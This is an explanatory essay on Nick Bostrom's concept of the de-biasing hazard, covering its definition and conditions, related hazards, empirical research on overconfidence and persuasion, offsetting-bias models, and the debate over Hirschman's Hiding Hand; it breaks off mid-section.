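# De-biasing hazard: when accurate information removes a useful bias

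## What did Bostrom mean by a de-biasing hazard?

A de-biasing hazard is the risk that accurate information does harm by weakening a useful bias. A bias here is a systematic error in judgment, one that leans in a predictable direction. Some biases benefit the person who has them or other people, and accurate information can remove that benefit, although people usually consider losing a bias a gain. The philosopher Nick Bostrom named this risk in *Information Hazards* (2011), which catalogues more than thirty kinds of hazard that come with knowledge.

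Bostrom defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that "may cause harm or enable some agent to cause harm". The examples range from the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen to a review that gives away the end of a film. Bostrom leaves out the harms of false information, such as persuading people that a carcinogenic drug is safe, because many of them are obvious. Bostrom also doesn't try to determine how common or serious the listed harms are, or how they compare with the benefits of information, which would be necessary before basing a policy on the list.

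### The passage and its examples

Bostrom sorts information hazards by their effects into six groups. He places the de-biasing hazard under "risks of irrationality and error", where the harm depends on somebody being irrational or believing something false. He discusses it in a single paragraph, which ends with a definition: "When our biases have individual or social benefits ..." The same passage appears word for word in a 2009 draft of the paper, also titled *Information Hazards*.

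All the examples concern people who think too well of themselves or their prospects. Overrating their own abilities might make them happier and more confident. Other people might also take their strong self-belief as a sign of competence, and so ally with them, promote them or vote for them. Information that corrects their self-image could take away these benefits.

In Bostrom's last example, entrepreneurs, inventors and young academics may overestimate their chances of success, and society may benefit from the excess risks they take as a result. If these occupations have net positive externalities, meaning that they do more good than harm to other people, Bostrom says it could be a good thing that unrealistic hopes of fame and fortune "seduce additional entrants into these fields".

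Bostrom qualifies nearly every verb in the passage with "might" or "could" and cites no study for any of the benefits. This fits the rest of the paper, whose stated goal is "to illuminate some features of the conceptual landscape". The examples show what a de-biasing hazard would look like, but whether people really gain from overrating themselves is an empirical question, which psychologists and economists have studied.

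### Four conditions

The definition comes apart into four conditions, all of which have to hold:

1. The information is true.
2. The person who receives it has a bias.
3. The bias benefits someone.
4. The information erodes the bias.

The first condition rules out much ordinary discouragement. A teacher who wrongly tells a gifted student to give up mathematics does harm, but the harm comes from false information. The second condition rules out people who know the odds and go ahead anyway. A novelist who knows that almost nobody earns a living from novels, and writes them for pleasure, has no mistaken belief that the statistics could correct.

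The biased person must also be the one who receives the information. In a de-biasing hazard, an overconfident candidate learns that they are mediocre, becomes less confident, and loses votes as a result. If voters learn this instead, the candidate loses the benefits of overconfidence but remains just as overconfident. That is another kind of harm from information, such as Bostrom's "embarrassment hazard", which covers damaging facts that come out about us.

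The fourth condition shouldn't be taken for granted, because people can hear a true and relevant fact and stay just as biased as they were. Bostrom mentions in a footnote that people who underrate themselves tend to ignore feedback that contradicts their low opinion. It would not be surprising if people who overrate themselves did something similar. Learning about bias can even make people more biased, by giving them clever arguments for dismissing inconvenient facts. If the information doesn't remove the bias, there is no de-biasing to cause harm.

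Meeting all four conditions doesn't show that anyone would be better off not knowing. The definition requires only a risk of harm. As the research group Convergence Analysis stresses in an explainer on Bostrom's concept, something can be an information hazard even if no harm has occurred or ever will. Even when harm does occur, it may be smaller than the value of knowing. Bostrom illustrates this in discussing a different hazard, using the example of a dying mother whose only son has just been killed in a faraway war. A letter with the news would fill her last days with despair, but it might still be better for her to get it. She may want to change her will, and people may trust each other less if they make a habit of hiding bad news. On some theories of well-being, a life also goes worse if it is lived in ignorance of the things it centres on, however pleasant the ignorance. Someone could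 say the same about a person who is happily mistaken about their own talents all their life.

### Whose benefit?

"Individual or social benefits" covers two things that can come apart, and in Bostrom's own examples they do.

Some invented numbers illustrate the entrepreneur example. A founder is considering putting $100,000 of savings into a company that has a 10% chance of paying out $400,000. The expected payout is $40,000, so the expected loss is $60,000. But the founder believes the chance is 50%, expects to come out $100,000 ahead, and plans to invest. If the company succeeds, other people will gain $800,000 from its products, so their expected gain at the true odds is $80,000. If someone shows the founder the real odds, the founder won't invest. That saves the founder an expected $60,000 but costs everyone else an expected $80,000, leaving society as a whole $20,000 worse off on average.

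Slightly different numbers reverse the result. If other people stand to gain only $500,000 from a success, their expected gain is $50,000, which is less than the founder's expected loss, and the truth leaves society better off by $10,000. The net externality is still positive, so Bostrom's condition holds, but the bias does more harm than good once the founder is counted as a member of society. For the bias to benefit society as a whole, the benefit to others has to exceed the biased person's loss, which is a stricter requirement than the one in the passage.

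In the signalling example, by contrast, the bias benefits the person who holds it and harms others. Someone who overrates themselves gets the promotion, a more capable colleague doesn't, and the employer ends up with the wrong manager. Information that corrected the error would harm the person promoted and do some good to nearly everyone else involved. Earlier in the paper, Bostrom says we need not call it a risk when the police learn where a criminal is hiding, since it can be right to harm the criminal, but it is an information hazard from the criminal's point of view. De-biasing hazards also depend on point of view, so a description of one needs to say who would be harmed.

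### Neighbouring hazards

Bostrom's catalogue lists the opposite case, the *biasing hazard*, just before the de-biasing hazard. In a biasing hazard, true information triggers or strengthens a bias and leads people further from the truth. His simplest example is someone with an inflated self-image who gets a good score on a trivia quiz. The score is slightly informative, but it makes the conceit worse. A de-biasing hazard differs in that the harm occurs even though the person's view of the world becomes more accurate.

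The same information can sometimes either correct a bias or replace it with a new one. An overconfident founder who reads about the failure rate of new companies may arrive at a realistic estimate, or may overcorrect and conclude that success is impossible. If the founder gives up a good venture because of that conclusion, the harm comes from the new error, and correcting it would help.

The dying mother illustrates the *disappointment hazard*, where bad news hurts because it is bad. She need not be biased. Her son had died on the battlefield, but her belief that he was alive may have been reasonable on the evidence she had. Disappointment and de-biasing hazards often occur together, because people who learn that they are less able than they thought tend to be sad about it. One way to separate them is to imagine the sadness gone and ask whether any harm remains. If an inventor takes the truth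 cheerfully but then abandons a machine that would have helped thousands of people, those people still lose its benefits. Of Bostrom's examples, only the first, that overrating ourselves makes us happier, gives no clear answer on this test, because there the good feeling is the benefit.

A *mindset hazard* is a risk to someone's whole attitude to life. Bostrom takes his example from Nietzsche, who warned that too much historical knowledge can sap the zest for living and stifle artistic innovation. The harm does not come from any particular fact, and the reader need not have held a mistaken belief beforehand. A de-biasing hazard is narrower because one can name the error and the information that removes it.

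### A hard case: free will

Soon after the paper came out, one reader asked whether the lack of free will might be an information hazard. If people behave well partly because they believe they choose freely, and science shows that they don't, then scientists could do harm by saying so in public. This example is a good test of the definition because it looks like a large-scale de-biasing hazard but has difficulty meeting the first condition.

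Philosophers don't agree that the belief in free will is false. In the 2020 survey of philosophers reported on PhilPeople's *Free will* page, with 1,758 respondents, 59% accepted or leaned towards compatibilism, the view that people can be free even if prior causes determine everything they do. Another 19% favoured libertarianism, the view that people have free will and determinism is false. Only 11% favoured the view that there is no free will. If either of the two larger camps is right, "you have no free will" is false, and the harm it does falls outside Bostrom's subject. A narrower claim, such as that our choices have causes in the brain that we are unaware of, may well be true, but it is much less obvious that anyone's good behaviour depends on denying it.

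Philosophers also disagree about whether believing in free will is beneficial. Saul Smilansky has argued that losing the belief would undermine moral behaviour, while Derk Pereboom, Gregg Caruso and others expect people to become less vengeful without it. In 2008 Kathleen Vohs and Jonathan Schooler reported that people who read a passage against free will cheated more on a test than people who read a neutral one. Many similar experiments followed, and in *Manipulating Belief in Free Will and Its Downstream Consequences*, Genschow, Cracco, Schneider and colleagues (2022) pooled 145 of them, 95 unpublished. Messages against free will lowered the belief by a little under a third of a standard deviation. They also appeared to increase antisocial behaviour by about a third of a standard deviation, but small studies produced most of that effect, and it fell to zero once Genschow and colleagues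 corrected for the tendency of small studies to report large results. They found no reliable effect on cheating, conformity or punishment either.

*Many Labs 5*, a preregistered attempt to repeat the 2008 experiment with 621 participants, found no difference in cheating. It also found no change in belief in free will, so the result is better evidence that the reading passage was weak than of what would happen to people who really lost the belief. The pooled results call for the same caution, to a lesser degree, because a slight dip in belief during a laboratory session is very different from a society that has stopped believing in free will. Still, calling this a de-biasing hazard requires showing that the belief is an error and that losing it does harm, and at present neither has been established.

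### What to do about a hazard

Bostrom's passage is much narrower than some current uses of the idea. He discusses one bias at a time and does not mention offsetting biases, where two errors push a decision in opposite directions and removing one leaves the other unchecked. Other authors developed that case. Bostrom also does not apply the de-biasing hazard to artificial intelligence. Elsewhere in the paper, he writes that machines with general reasoning abilities beyond our own would pose an existential risk, but that risk comes from the machines themselves and does not involve useful illusions about them.

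Bostrom also does not recommend hiding the truth from people who benefit from a bias. His closing discussion covers all information hazards together, and he begins it by suggesting that "in many cases, the best response is no response". The benefits of information may be so large that we still invest too little in it even after counting every hazard, and ignorance has its own dangers. People can also tolerate a hazard or insure against it. They can reduce one without censorship by putting less effort into finding or spreading a certain kind of information, as a filmgoer does by skipping reviews, or by choosing a better format or context for it. Where the danger lies in knowing only part of the truth, they can supply the rest. Sometimes a policy change removes the problem. For example, if an insurance market suffers because customers know more than insurers about their own health, publicly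 funded health care avoids that harm.

Bostrom is wary of secrecy and notes that restrictions on information have often served special interests. He ends by describing two opposed attitudes without choosing between them. The first is that universities should stop treating the pursuit of truth as an unquestioned good and think harder about which areas of knowledge to promote. The second is that we do better on balance to stay loyal to free inquiry, partly because making exceptions when it is convenient could damage the norm of truthfulness.

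None of these remedies is specific to de-biasing hazards, but the insurance example suggests one that would suit the entrepreneur. The founder with the 10% chance has an expected loss of $60,000, while other people have an expected gain of $80,000. If they paid the founder $70,000 up front, a founder who knew the true odds would have good reason to go ahead, and both sides could expect to be $10,000 better off. Finding the right founders to pay would be hard, but society would get risky ventures without needing founders to overestimate their chances.

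## Do people gain from overrating themselves, and does the truth take the gain away?

Society needs a substitute for founders' overconfidence only if that overconfidence does some good. Bostrom suggested that it might. *Adaptive Biases in the Wild*, the introduction to a journal special issue on overconfidence and other biases, goes further and suggests that useful biases may be pervasive in human thinking.

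Many studies have tested whether people gain from overrating themselves, but far fewer have looked at whether the truth takes the gain away.

### Happiness

The best-known argument that an inflated view of oneself is healthy comes from a 1988 article by the psychologists Shelley Taylor and Jonathon Brown. Clinical psychologists had often considered such illusions a sign of poor adjustment. Taylor and Brown argued that these illusions accompany a readiness to act, a sense of mastery and resistance to stress, so people who hold them should feel better, achieve more and be more popular.

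Thirty years later, Dufner, Gebauer and colleagues (2018), in *Self-Enhancement and Psychological Adjustment*, pooled 299 samples covering 126,916 people. They compared self-enhancement, the tendency to hold unrealistically positive views of oneself, with life satisfaction, mood and symptoms of depression. People who self-enhanced more reported doing better on these measures, but the link was weak. The correlation was 0.18, which means that differences in self-enhancement account for about 3% of the differences in how well people say they are doing.

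People who flatter themselves about their intelligence may also flatter themselves about their happiness. When friends, relatives or clinicians did the rating instead, the correlation fell to 0.12, across 29 studies and 4,760 people, so self-flattery may explain part of the link, but probably not all of it. In half of these studies, participants could choose their raters, which might have favoured the self-enhancers, but the correlation was no lower in the studies where they couldn't.

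The 0.12 figure excludes three studies in which observers rated self-enhancers as less well adjusted. Dufner and colleagues had a good reason to leave them out. The studies measured self-enhancement by subtracting observers' ratings from people's self-ratings, and then asked observers how well adjusted the same people were. Anyone the observers disliked would automatically score high on self-enhancement and low on adjustment.

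A more serious problem is that most of the studies had no outside check on people's self-image. They used questionnaires about narcissism, for example, or asked people to compare themselves with the average person. Someone who claims to be a better leader than most may be right, in which case there is no bias to correct. Only 25 of the studies with self-rated adjustment compared people's self-image with a test score or other people's opinions. The correlation in those was 0.20, so real ability doesn't seem to explain the result.

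It is harder to show that the illusions cause the happiness. In ten studies that followed 1,432 people over time, self-enhancement predicted later adjustment even after allowing for how well adjusted people were at the start (a standardised effect of 0.14). This is better evidence than measuring people only once, but a cheerful temperament could still produce both self-enhancement and good adjustment. The correlation between the two was about the same among people facing illness, unemployment or other adversity (0.16) as among everyone else, so illusions don't seem to help more when life goes badly, contrary to what some of their defenders have suggested.

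Thinking well of oneself is also different from thinking *too* well of oneself. Humberg, Dufner and colleagues (2019), in *Is accurate, positive, or inflated self-perception most advantageous for psychological adjustment?*, treat these as rival explanations and describe earlier findings as "mixed and even contradictory". If a good opinion of oneself is what makes people happy, someone who loses an illusion might recover by finding something they really are good at. The correlations can't show whether this would happen, because they compare different people instead of following one person whose self-image is corrected.

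### Status and persuasion

The evidence is better for Bostrom's suggestion that other people take self-belief as a sign of competence. In 2012 Anderson, Brion, Moore and Kennedy reported that highly confident people gained higher status in groups whether or not their ability justified the confidence. But *When overconfidence is revealed to others* notes that in these settings the rest of the group was unlikely to find out how able anyone really was.

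How well people know each other seems to matter. In a second meta-analysis, Dufner and colleagues found that strangers rated self-enhancers slightly more favourably than other people (a correlation of 0.11), while people who had met them before did not (−0.04, indistinguishable from zero). People who overrated their own competence and assertiveness also struck others as a little less warm. Of Bostrom's examples, overconfidence could therefore help a good deal in an election, because most voters never get to know the candidate, but it should help less with a promotion if the manager has worked with the person for years.

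*Deception and Self-Deception* (Schwardmann and van der Weele, 2017) tested persuasion directly, with 288 participants in a Munich laboratory. Everyone took a reasoning test in a group of four. Half of them, the "contestants", then learned that they could earn 15 euros by convincing other participants in interviews that they had come in the top two of their group. Before the interviews, everyone privately estimated their chance of being in the top two, and could win money for an honest answer. The true average has to be 50%, but those who didn't know about the interviews put their chances at 57.8% on average, and the contestants at 62.0%. The difference between the two groups only just reached statistical significance, but a repeat with 400 people found a slightly larger one.

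Next, each contestant saw a coloured ball. A black ball meant "probably top two" and a red ball meant "probably not", and the colour was right three times in four. This let the experimenters compare contestants who had done equally well but received different news. The contestants then met four "employers" one at a time and told each, in a single sentence, how likely they thought they were to have come in the top two. Employers could earn money by judging them accurately.

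In the main version of the experiment, employers rated contestants who had seen a black ball almost 6 percentage points more likely to be in the top two than equally able contestants who had seen a red one. Each extra point of private confidence raised the employer's estimate by about a third of a point. Roughly half of the effect came from the bolder claims confident contestants made, and the rest seems to have come from how they looked and sounded.

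This is close to a small-scale de-biasing hazard. A contestant who had done badly and saw a red ball received accurate news, became less confident, and so was less convincing. The estimate also includes contestants who had done well and were misled by the red ball, but there is no obvious reason for confidence to work differently for them. Each employer's four estimates had to add up to 200%, so whatever a contestant lost by hearing the truth, the others gained.

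Confidence may not help people persuade a more careful audience. In a third of the sessions, employers first took a three-minute tutorial on spotting lies. In those sessions, confidence no longer helped contestants, and employers were better at picking out the ones who had done well. Schwardmann and van der Weele put little weight on this result, because the red and black balls happened to fall unevenly in those sessions. In a separate experiment, Soldà, Ke and colleagues (2020) also found that people overestimated their performance more when they expected to have to persuade others, and that the extra confidence made them more persuasive.

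### Performance

Bostrom doesn't list better performance among the benefits of overrating ourselves, though many people would put it first. Psychologists have asked people what characters in short stories, such as someone with a new business, ought to believe about their chances. People recommended an accurate estimate for characters who were still deciding what to do, but one about 8 percentage points too high for those already carrying out their plan.

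To test whether optimism helps, the experimenters gave made-up feedback to 203 people who were about to take a maths test. They told some, chosen at random, to expect to get 70% of the answers right, and told the others to expect 30%. The first group became much more optimistic, expecting 68% on average against 47% in the second. The first group then scored 45% and the second 44%. Other people, who knew about the set-up and could win money for accurate predictions, had predicted scores of 67% and 55%.

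A rough calculation based on the size of the groups suggests that the real benefit could be up to about 7 points, but not the 12 that people predicted. When the experimenters repeated the test in person with Berkeley students, the two groups scored almost exactly the same.

Optimism did make people persist. In another experiment, 310 people searched crowded pictures for the cartoon character Waldo after being told they were either good or bad at it. The optimists searched for 15.0 minutes and the pessimists for 12.4. But the optimists found 5.6 of the 12 Waldos and the pessimists found 5.3, a difference that could easily be chance.

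So people who learn the truth about their ability may give up sooner without doing noticeably worse in the meantime. But these tasks took only a few minutes, and an extra fifth of effort might matter more for a doctoral thesis or a company. That effort could also be wasted if the project was never going to work.

### Inventors and the advice to stop

Some Canadian inventors received advice that was closer to a real de-biasing message. They had paid a centre that grew out of the University of Waterloo to assess their inventions, and it advised them to stop. *Inventor Perseverance after Being Told to Quit* (Åstebro, Jeffrey and Adomdza, 2007) found that 29% kept spending money after this advice and 51% kept spending time. *Seeking the Roots of Entrepreneurship* (Åstebro, Herz and colleagues, 2014) reports that the sample was 820 inventors and that the further efforts turned out to have little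 or no value.

The inventors were more optimistic and more overconfident than the general population. After being advised to stop, optimists spent 166% more than pessimists. Overconfidence in their own judgment made no difference to spending, but past spending did: inventors who had already spent $10,000, for example, spent another $10,000. Some inventors therefore continued not only out of optimism but also because of the money they had already spent.

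The advice may have persuaded most of the inventors, since 71% stopped spending money. That figure doesn't show how many would have stopped anyway, or whether those who stopped had become more realistic about their chances. But it's hard to see how the truth harmed the inventors themselves, since those who ignored it mostly lost by doing so.

Neither paper reports evidence that anyone else gained from the inventors' persistence. An invention can benefit the public without enriching its inventor if a rival copies the idea or learns from the failure. But inventions that produce little or no value for their inventors will often have few customers who benefit. Unless the spillovers were large, the public probably lost little when inventors followed the advice to stop.

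Discouraging inventors in general could do real damage, because it could deter the few who would succeed along with the rest. Astebro (2003), in *The Return to Independent Invention*, examined 1,091 inventions, of which only 7% to 9% reached the market. Of the 75 that did, 60% lost money, while six returned more than 1,400%. Someone who had invested in all the inventions would have earned an average of 11.4%, more than from a safe investment but less than from high-risk securities over the long run, and most of that gain would have come from a handful of successes.

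An assessment of a particular invention can discourage weak projects without discouraging promising ones, and Astebro found that some classes of invention with higher returns could be identified in advance. A general statistic such as "nine in ten inventions never reach the market" is just as true but discourages everyone equally. If de-biasing inventors ever harms society, it is more likely to do so through statistics like this.

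The same lopsided pattern appears among companies. Six years after 510,654 American businesses were founded in 1996, more than half had failed, while 175 had annual sales above $100 million. If overconfidence persuaded the founders of even a few of those 175 to start, it may have greatly benefited other people. But Åstebro and colleagues, who report these figures, found no single explanation of why people become entrepreneurs when the returns are so poor for the risk. Some founders may be overconfident, while others may know the odds and like risk, or like running their own business enough to accept less money.

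### Does bad news get through?

A well-known 2011 experiment by Tali Sharot, Christoph Korn and Raymond Dolan seemed to show that people discount bad news about their own future. Participants estimated their chances of suffering misfortunes such as burglary or Alzheimer's disease, learned how common each one was among people like them, and then estimated again. They changed their estimates more when the real figure was better than they had guessed than when it was worse.

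In 2016 Punit Shah and colleagues argued that this pattern was a statistical artefact. One problem is that a person's own risk can differ from the average. Suppose a woman knows that 30% of people get burgled at some point, but puts her own chance at 20% because she lives on the tenth floor. She learns nothing new when she is told the average, so she is right to stick to 20%. But an experimenter who compares the two numbers will conclude that she ignored bad news. Shah and colleagues used simulations to show that even unbiased people could appear to favour good news on this kind of test. In five experiments of their own, they found no evidence that people really do. They also thought that every available way of testing for it had important weaknesses, so the matter is not settled. Still, the 2011 result is a poor basis for assuming that people ignore bad news.

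The experiments on confidence and performance point to something in between. In Munich, the coloured balls changed people's beliefs a good deal, and the contestants' average estimate fell from 62.0% to 58.3%, which was still too high. In one version of the maths experiment, people who received no feedback expected to get 50% right. A forecast of 70% raised expectations to 64%, while a forecast of 30% lowered them only to 48%. The small drop need not show resistance to bad news, because the forecast was invented and the people who heard it were right to doubt it, going on to score 45%.

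People can also avoid bad news before it reaches them. When Soldà and colleagues let participants gather information about their own performance, participants searched in ways that made good news more likely. Dufner and colleagues describe research on how people respond to failures they can't avoid, such as by questioning the test, deciding that the ability doesn't matter, or forgetting the result. Publishing a discouraging statistic therefore may not make overconfident people realistic, and the people most ready to believe it may be those who were never overconfident.

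Little research has been done on correcting founders' hopes, the case that matters most for Bostrom's argument. *Breaking the Status-Quo*, a paper on entrepreneurs' tendency to stick with existing arrangements, quotes a 2025 complaint that entrepreneurship research has "under-explored the vital area of debiasing".

### Which examples hold up

The signalling example has the strongest support. In experiments that raised or lowered people's confidence, their persuasiveness changed in the same direction. This is evidence both that the bias helps and that accurate information can remove the benefit, though the benefit is modest and clearest among strangers.

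Overrating ourselves probably makes us slightly happier, but there is no evidence that correcting the error makes people lastingly unhappy. The gain looks small enough that the advantages of knowing the truth, such as choosing a career that suits us, could easily outweigh it.

Entrepreneurs are the only example in which the truth might harm society as a whole, and the evidence for this example is the weakest. The inventors show that optimism can keep people working on bad projects at their own expense. Optimism may also lead people to start enough good projects to benefit society overall, but that is still a guess.

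## What happens when one of two offsetting biases is corrected?

Overconfidence can help people by offsetting another bias. For example, someone who tends to put off work may start only because they overrate their chances of success. Accurate information about those chances could then do harm, which fits Bostrom's definition of a de-biasing hazard. Economists had analyzed this case several years before Bostrom named the hazard.

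### The theory of second best

Besharov (2004) argues in *Second-Best Considerations in Correcting Cognitive Biases* that whether we should try to make an overconfident friend more realistic depends on the friend's other biases. The argument comes from the theory of second best, which the economists Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster set out in 1956. According to the theory, when a system falls short of the ideal in several ways at once, fixing one fault can make things worse, because that fault may have been compensating for another.

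Suppose a student ought to spend ten hours preparing for an exam. Present bias, which gives the immediate effort too much weight, takes off four hours. Overconfidence about how much each hour will achieve adds three, and fear of regretting a lack of effort adds one, so the student studies for ten hours. If a tutor corrects only the overconfidence, the total falls to seven. If the tutor also corrects the present bias but doesn't know about the fear of regret, the total is eleven.

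Besharov's model contains the same three biases and leads to the same conclusion, that correcting all the biases we know about can help or harm if there are others we don't know about. This also means that finding biases behind a decision doesn't show that the decision is bad. A psychologist who tested this student would find three biases, even though the student is studying for the right number of hours.

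Besharov cites a more realistic example from the economist Matthew Rabin. People tend to save too little for retirement, but if they also overestimate how much they will want to spend when they are old, they may end up saving about the right amount. An adviser who corrected only the overestimate would leave them poorer in old age.

An ambiguous effect can still be beneficial. If the student also underrated the benefits of studying, both errors would reduce the hours, and correcting either would help. The theory of second best is a good reason to find out which way someone's other biases push before correcting one of them, but not to assume that the biases cancel out. Besharov suggests that they might cancel out if something weeds out bad decisions. This seems plausible for choices that people make often and get quick feedback on, but less so for rare ones such as founding a company.

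### Overconfidence against procrastination

In *Self-Confidence and Personal Motivation*, Bénabou and Tirole (2002) model how overconfidence can offset present bias. A person plans today whether to do a task tomorrow. The task will take effort *c* tomorrow and, if it succeeds, yield a benefit *V* the day after. The chance of success, θ, depends on the person's ability.

Two numbers describe how the person values the future. The first, δ, is the ordinary discount factor, and each day of waiting multiplies a payoff's value by δ. The second, β, measures present bias. When β is below 1, the person further discounts every payoff that isn't immediate.

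Today, the cost and the payoff both lie in the future, so β reduces both equally and doesn't affect the plan. The person wants to do the task if δθ*V* > *c*, or equivalently if θ > *c*/(δ*V*). Tomorrow, the cost will be immediate, so β will reduce only the payoff. The person will then act only if they believe θ is above a higher threshold, *c*/(βδ*V*).

Someone who knows their chance of success lies between the two thresholds will plan to do the task and then put it off. Someone with the same chance who believes it is above the higher threshold will do the task as planned. Overconfidence can therefore prevent procrastination.

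As an illustration, let *c* be 3, *V* be 10, δ be 1 and β be 0.6. The planner's threshold is then 0.3 and the doer's is 0.5. The person doesn't know their chance of success, only how likely each of three values is:

| Chance of success (θ) | Probability | Net gain from doing the task (10θ − 3) | Acts if they know θ and β is 0.6? | Acts if they know θ and β is 0.9? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 20% | −1 | No | No |
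| 0.4 | 30% | +1 | No | Yes |
| 0.8 | 50% | +5 | Yes | Yes |

Without further information, the person estimates their chance at the average, 0.56, and does the task because this is above 0.5. If they learn that their chance is 0.2, they drop a task that wasn't worth doing and save 1. If they learn that it is 0.4, they put off a task that was worth doing and lose 1. Learning that it is 0.8 changes nothing. The planner, who discounts all of this by β, values the information at 0.6 × (0.2 − 0.3) = −0.06, so they would rather not know, even if the information were free.

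With a β of 0.9, the doer's threshold falls to 0.33. Someone who learns that their chance is 0.4 now does the task anyway, so the loss disappears. The information still deters people whose chance is 0.2, which makes it worth 0.9 × 0.2 = +0.18. Treating the present bias has removed the hazard. A deadline or a study partner might have a similar effect, letting people learn the truth about their abilities without losing their motivation.

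Learning the truth can also motivate people who underestimate their chances. Suppose the probabilities in the table were 40%, 30% and 30%. The average would be 0.44, so the person would never start. Learning θ could then only help, because the person would have a 30% chance of discovering a task worth 5. The information would be worth 0.6 × 0.3 × 5 = +0.9. Bénabou and Tirole expect people in this position to be eager for feedback.

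The belief in the main example, 0.56, is exactly right on average, so it may seem odd to call it a bias. Among many people who hold it, those whose real chance is 0.2 or 0.4 overrate themselves, and those whose real chance is 0.8 underrate themselves. Strictly speaking, the example shows that ignorance can be useful, but it is easy to turn into a clear de-biasing hazard. If a vain person has a real chance of 0.4 and always believes it is 0.56, learning the truth will stop them from doing a task that is worth doing.

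The model shows that this can happen but not how often it does. The hazard affects only people between the two thresholds, a range that shrinks as present bias becomes milder. It also exists only if the extra effort pays off. In the Waldo experiment, optimists searched longer than pessimists but found hardly any more Waldos.

### Why it is hard to protect a useful illusion

So far, the person has avoided information before finding out whether it is good or bad. Bénabou and Tirole also consider people who get bad news and then try to forget it, for example by dwelling on praise or looking for reasons to dismiss a critic. They assume people are at least partly aware of doing this. Someone who remembers only praise then can't be sure there was no criticism, so good news becomes less convincing. Bénabou and Tirole call this the self-doubt effect.

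Suppose people facing the same task get good news if their chance of success is 0.8 and bad news if it is 0.4, and always forget the bad news. If half of them get good news, they all estimate their chance at 0.6, which is enough for them to act. Forgetting helps because people with a 0.4 chance do a worthwhile task, and so do people with a 0.8 chance.

But if only a fifth of them get good news, they all estimate their chance at 0.48, and nobody acts. Even the most able people, who had no bad news to forget, don't trust their memory of having had none, so they miss a gain of 5. They would have been better off if they habitually remembered everything.

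Bénabou and Tirole compare people in this position to a ruler whose courtiers are afraid to bring bad news, or a child whose parents praise everything. They conclude that looking on the bright side can help people who have weak willpower and face very difficult tasks. People with milder present bias and moderately challenging tasks do better when they are honest with themselves, but they may get stuck in denial anyway. Bénabou and Tirole quote Charles Darwin, who always wrote down facts that contradicted his results because he found he forgot them more easily than favourable ones.

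### Do planners' errors cancel out?

The economist Albert Hirschman argued in *The principle of the hiding hand* (1967) that offsetting errors help explain how large development projects succeed. Planners underestimate the difficulties ahead, but they also underestimate their own creativity in solving problems. If they saw the difficulties clearly, they would turn down projects they could complete. Hirschman therefore thought it could be fortunate that a "Hiding Hand" concealed the difficulties until it was too late to back out.

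Hirschman's main example is the Karnaphuli paper mill in East Pakistan, now Bangladesh. The mill got about 85% of its raw material from nearby bamboo forests. A few years after it opened, the bamboo flowered and died, as it does once every 50 to 70 years. The dead bamboo was useless because it fell apart on its way down the river. The managers imported pulp, collected bamboo from villages across the region, cut other timber and began research on faster-growing plants. Hirschman thought the mill might end up with a more varied supply than its planners had intended.

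The danger in a case like this comes from correcting only one of the errors. Suppose planners expect a project to cost 100 and bring benefits of 120, but the true figures are 130 and 140. They would approve it, and they would be right to. They would cancel it if they learned only the true cost, but go ahead if they also learned the true benefits. Bostrom's suggestion of supplying the rest of the truth would work here, provided that somebody knows it. Hirschman doubted that anyone would, because creativity "always comes as a surprise to us".

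Flyvbjerg and Sunstein (2015), in *The Principle of the Malevolent Hiding Hand*, tested Hirschman's idea with data on 2,062 dams, railways, roads and other projects in 104 countries, whereas Hirschman had studied eleven projects. On average, costs were 39% higher than planners had forecast and benefits were 10% lower, so the planners were too optimistic about both.

Only 327 of the projects had figures for both costs and benefits. In 22% of these, benefits exceeded their forecast by more than costs exceeded theirs, which Flyvbjerg and Sunstein count as support for Hirschman. One of the supporting cases is a Danish toll bridge that cost 45% more than planned but had benefits 90% higher than forecast.

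For these figures, Flyvbjerg and Sunstein used construction costs as a proxy for costs, and first-year use, such as the traffic on a road, as a proxy for benefits. A project that solved its problems later might therefore look like a failure. They reply that projects with disappointing first years tend to keep disappointing. In *The Fallacy of Beneficial Ignorance* (2016), Flyvbjerg gives the example of the Channel Tunnel, which after more than five years had only 45% of the train passengers forecast for its first year.

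A more serious problem is that the 78% can include projects that were well worth building. If a project was expected to cost 100 and bring benefits of 200, but costs 130 and brings the same benefits, it counts against Hirschman even though its benefits exceed its cost by 70. If knowing the true cost would have deterred the planners, their ignorance was useful. The 22% can also include projects that cost less than expected and had no hidden difficulties to overcome. So the 78/22 split doesn't measure how often ignorance is useful.

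The averages are better evidence against Hirschman. His argument holds only if planners underestimate what they will achieve, but in these data they usually overestimated it. Underestimating costs and overestimating benefits both make a project look more attractive than it is. When two errors push in the same direction, correcting either should improve decisions.

Flyvbjerg found that across the 327 projects, the losses in the larger group outweighed the gains in the smaller one, whereas among inventions a few great successes can make up for many disappointments. He also reports that Hirschman privately admitted that he had wanted to emphasise unexpected successes, which makes the original eleven projects weak evidence.

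Ika (2018), in *Beneficial or Detrimental Ignorance*, objects that this test is based on a straw man version of Hirschman's argument. Hirschman was interested in how people solve problems and in effects nobody planned, while the test covers only narrow costs and benefits. A project can go badly over budget and still succeed in its wider aims. Ika examined 161 World Bank-funded projects and found Hirschman's pattern more common than the combination of high costs and low benefits.

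Flyvbjerg (2018), in *Planning Fallacy or Hiding Hand*, points out that Ika's data came from a survey in which World Bank supervisors recalled a project they knew and rated its performance on a seven-point scale. People tend to remember their projects kindly. Ika also counted four of the seven points as success and only three as failure, so even random answers would have favoured Hirschman. Flyvbjerg cites a review of transport projects which found that wider effects, where they exist at all, typically add 10% to 20% to the benefits.

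According to Flyvbjerg, Ika found high costs combined with low benefits in 3% of the projects, and Hirschman's pattern four times as often. That would be about 12%, so Hirschman's pattern doesn't seem to have been typical in Ika's sample either.

Flyvbjerg accepts that the Hiding Hand exists, in about a fifth of projects, but denies that it is typical. How far this contradicts Hirschman depends partly on which version of his argument is used. Hirschman wrote in his book that people "typically" take on tasks because they look easier than they are, but in his magazine article he wrote only that they "are apt to". The mill now gives his argument little support, since even Ika calls it "a disastrous development failure".

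Hirschman called the Hiding Hand a crutch and hoped that describing it would help planners do without it. He also warned that people have to be "rather lucky" for it to lead them to problems they can solve.

### Does caution need a false belief?

If a false belief is useful because it makes people act sensibly, perhaps they could act the same way while believing the truth. This idea came up in a 2007 exchange on the blog Overcoming Bias. In *Useful bias* (2007), Adrian Tschoegl described a trick from his training as an infantry officer. A soldier who walks through a wood towards a point on a road will drift a little off course and won't know which way to turn on reaching the road. The trick is to aim well to the left of the point, then turn right at the road.

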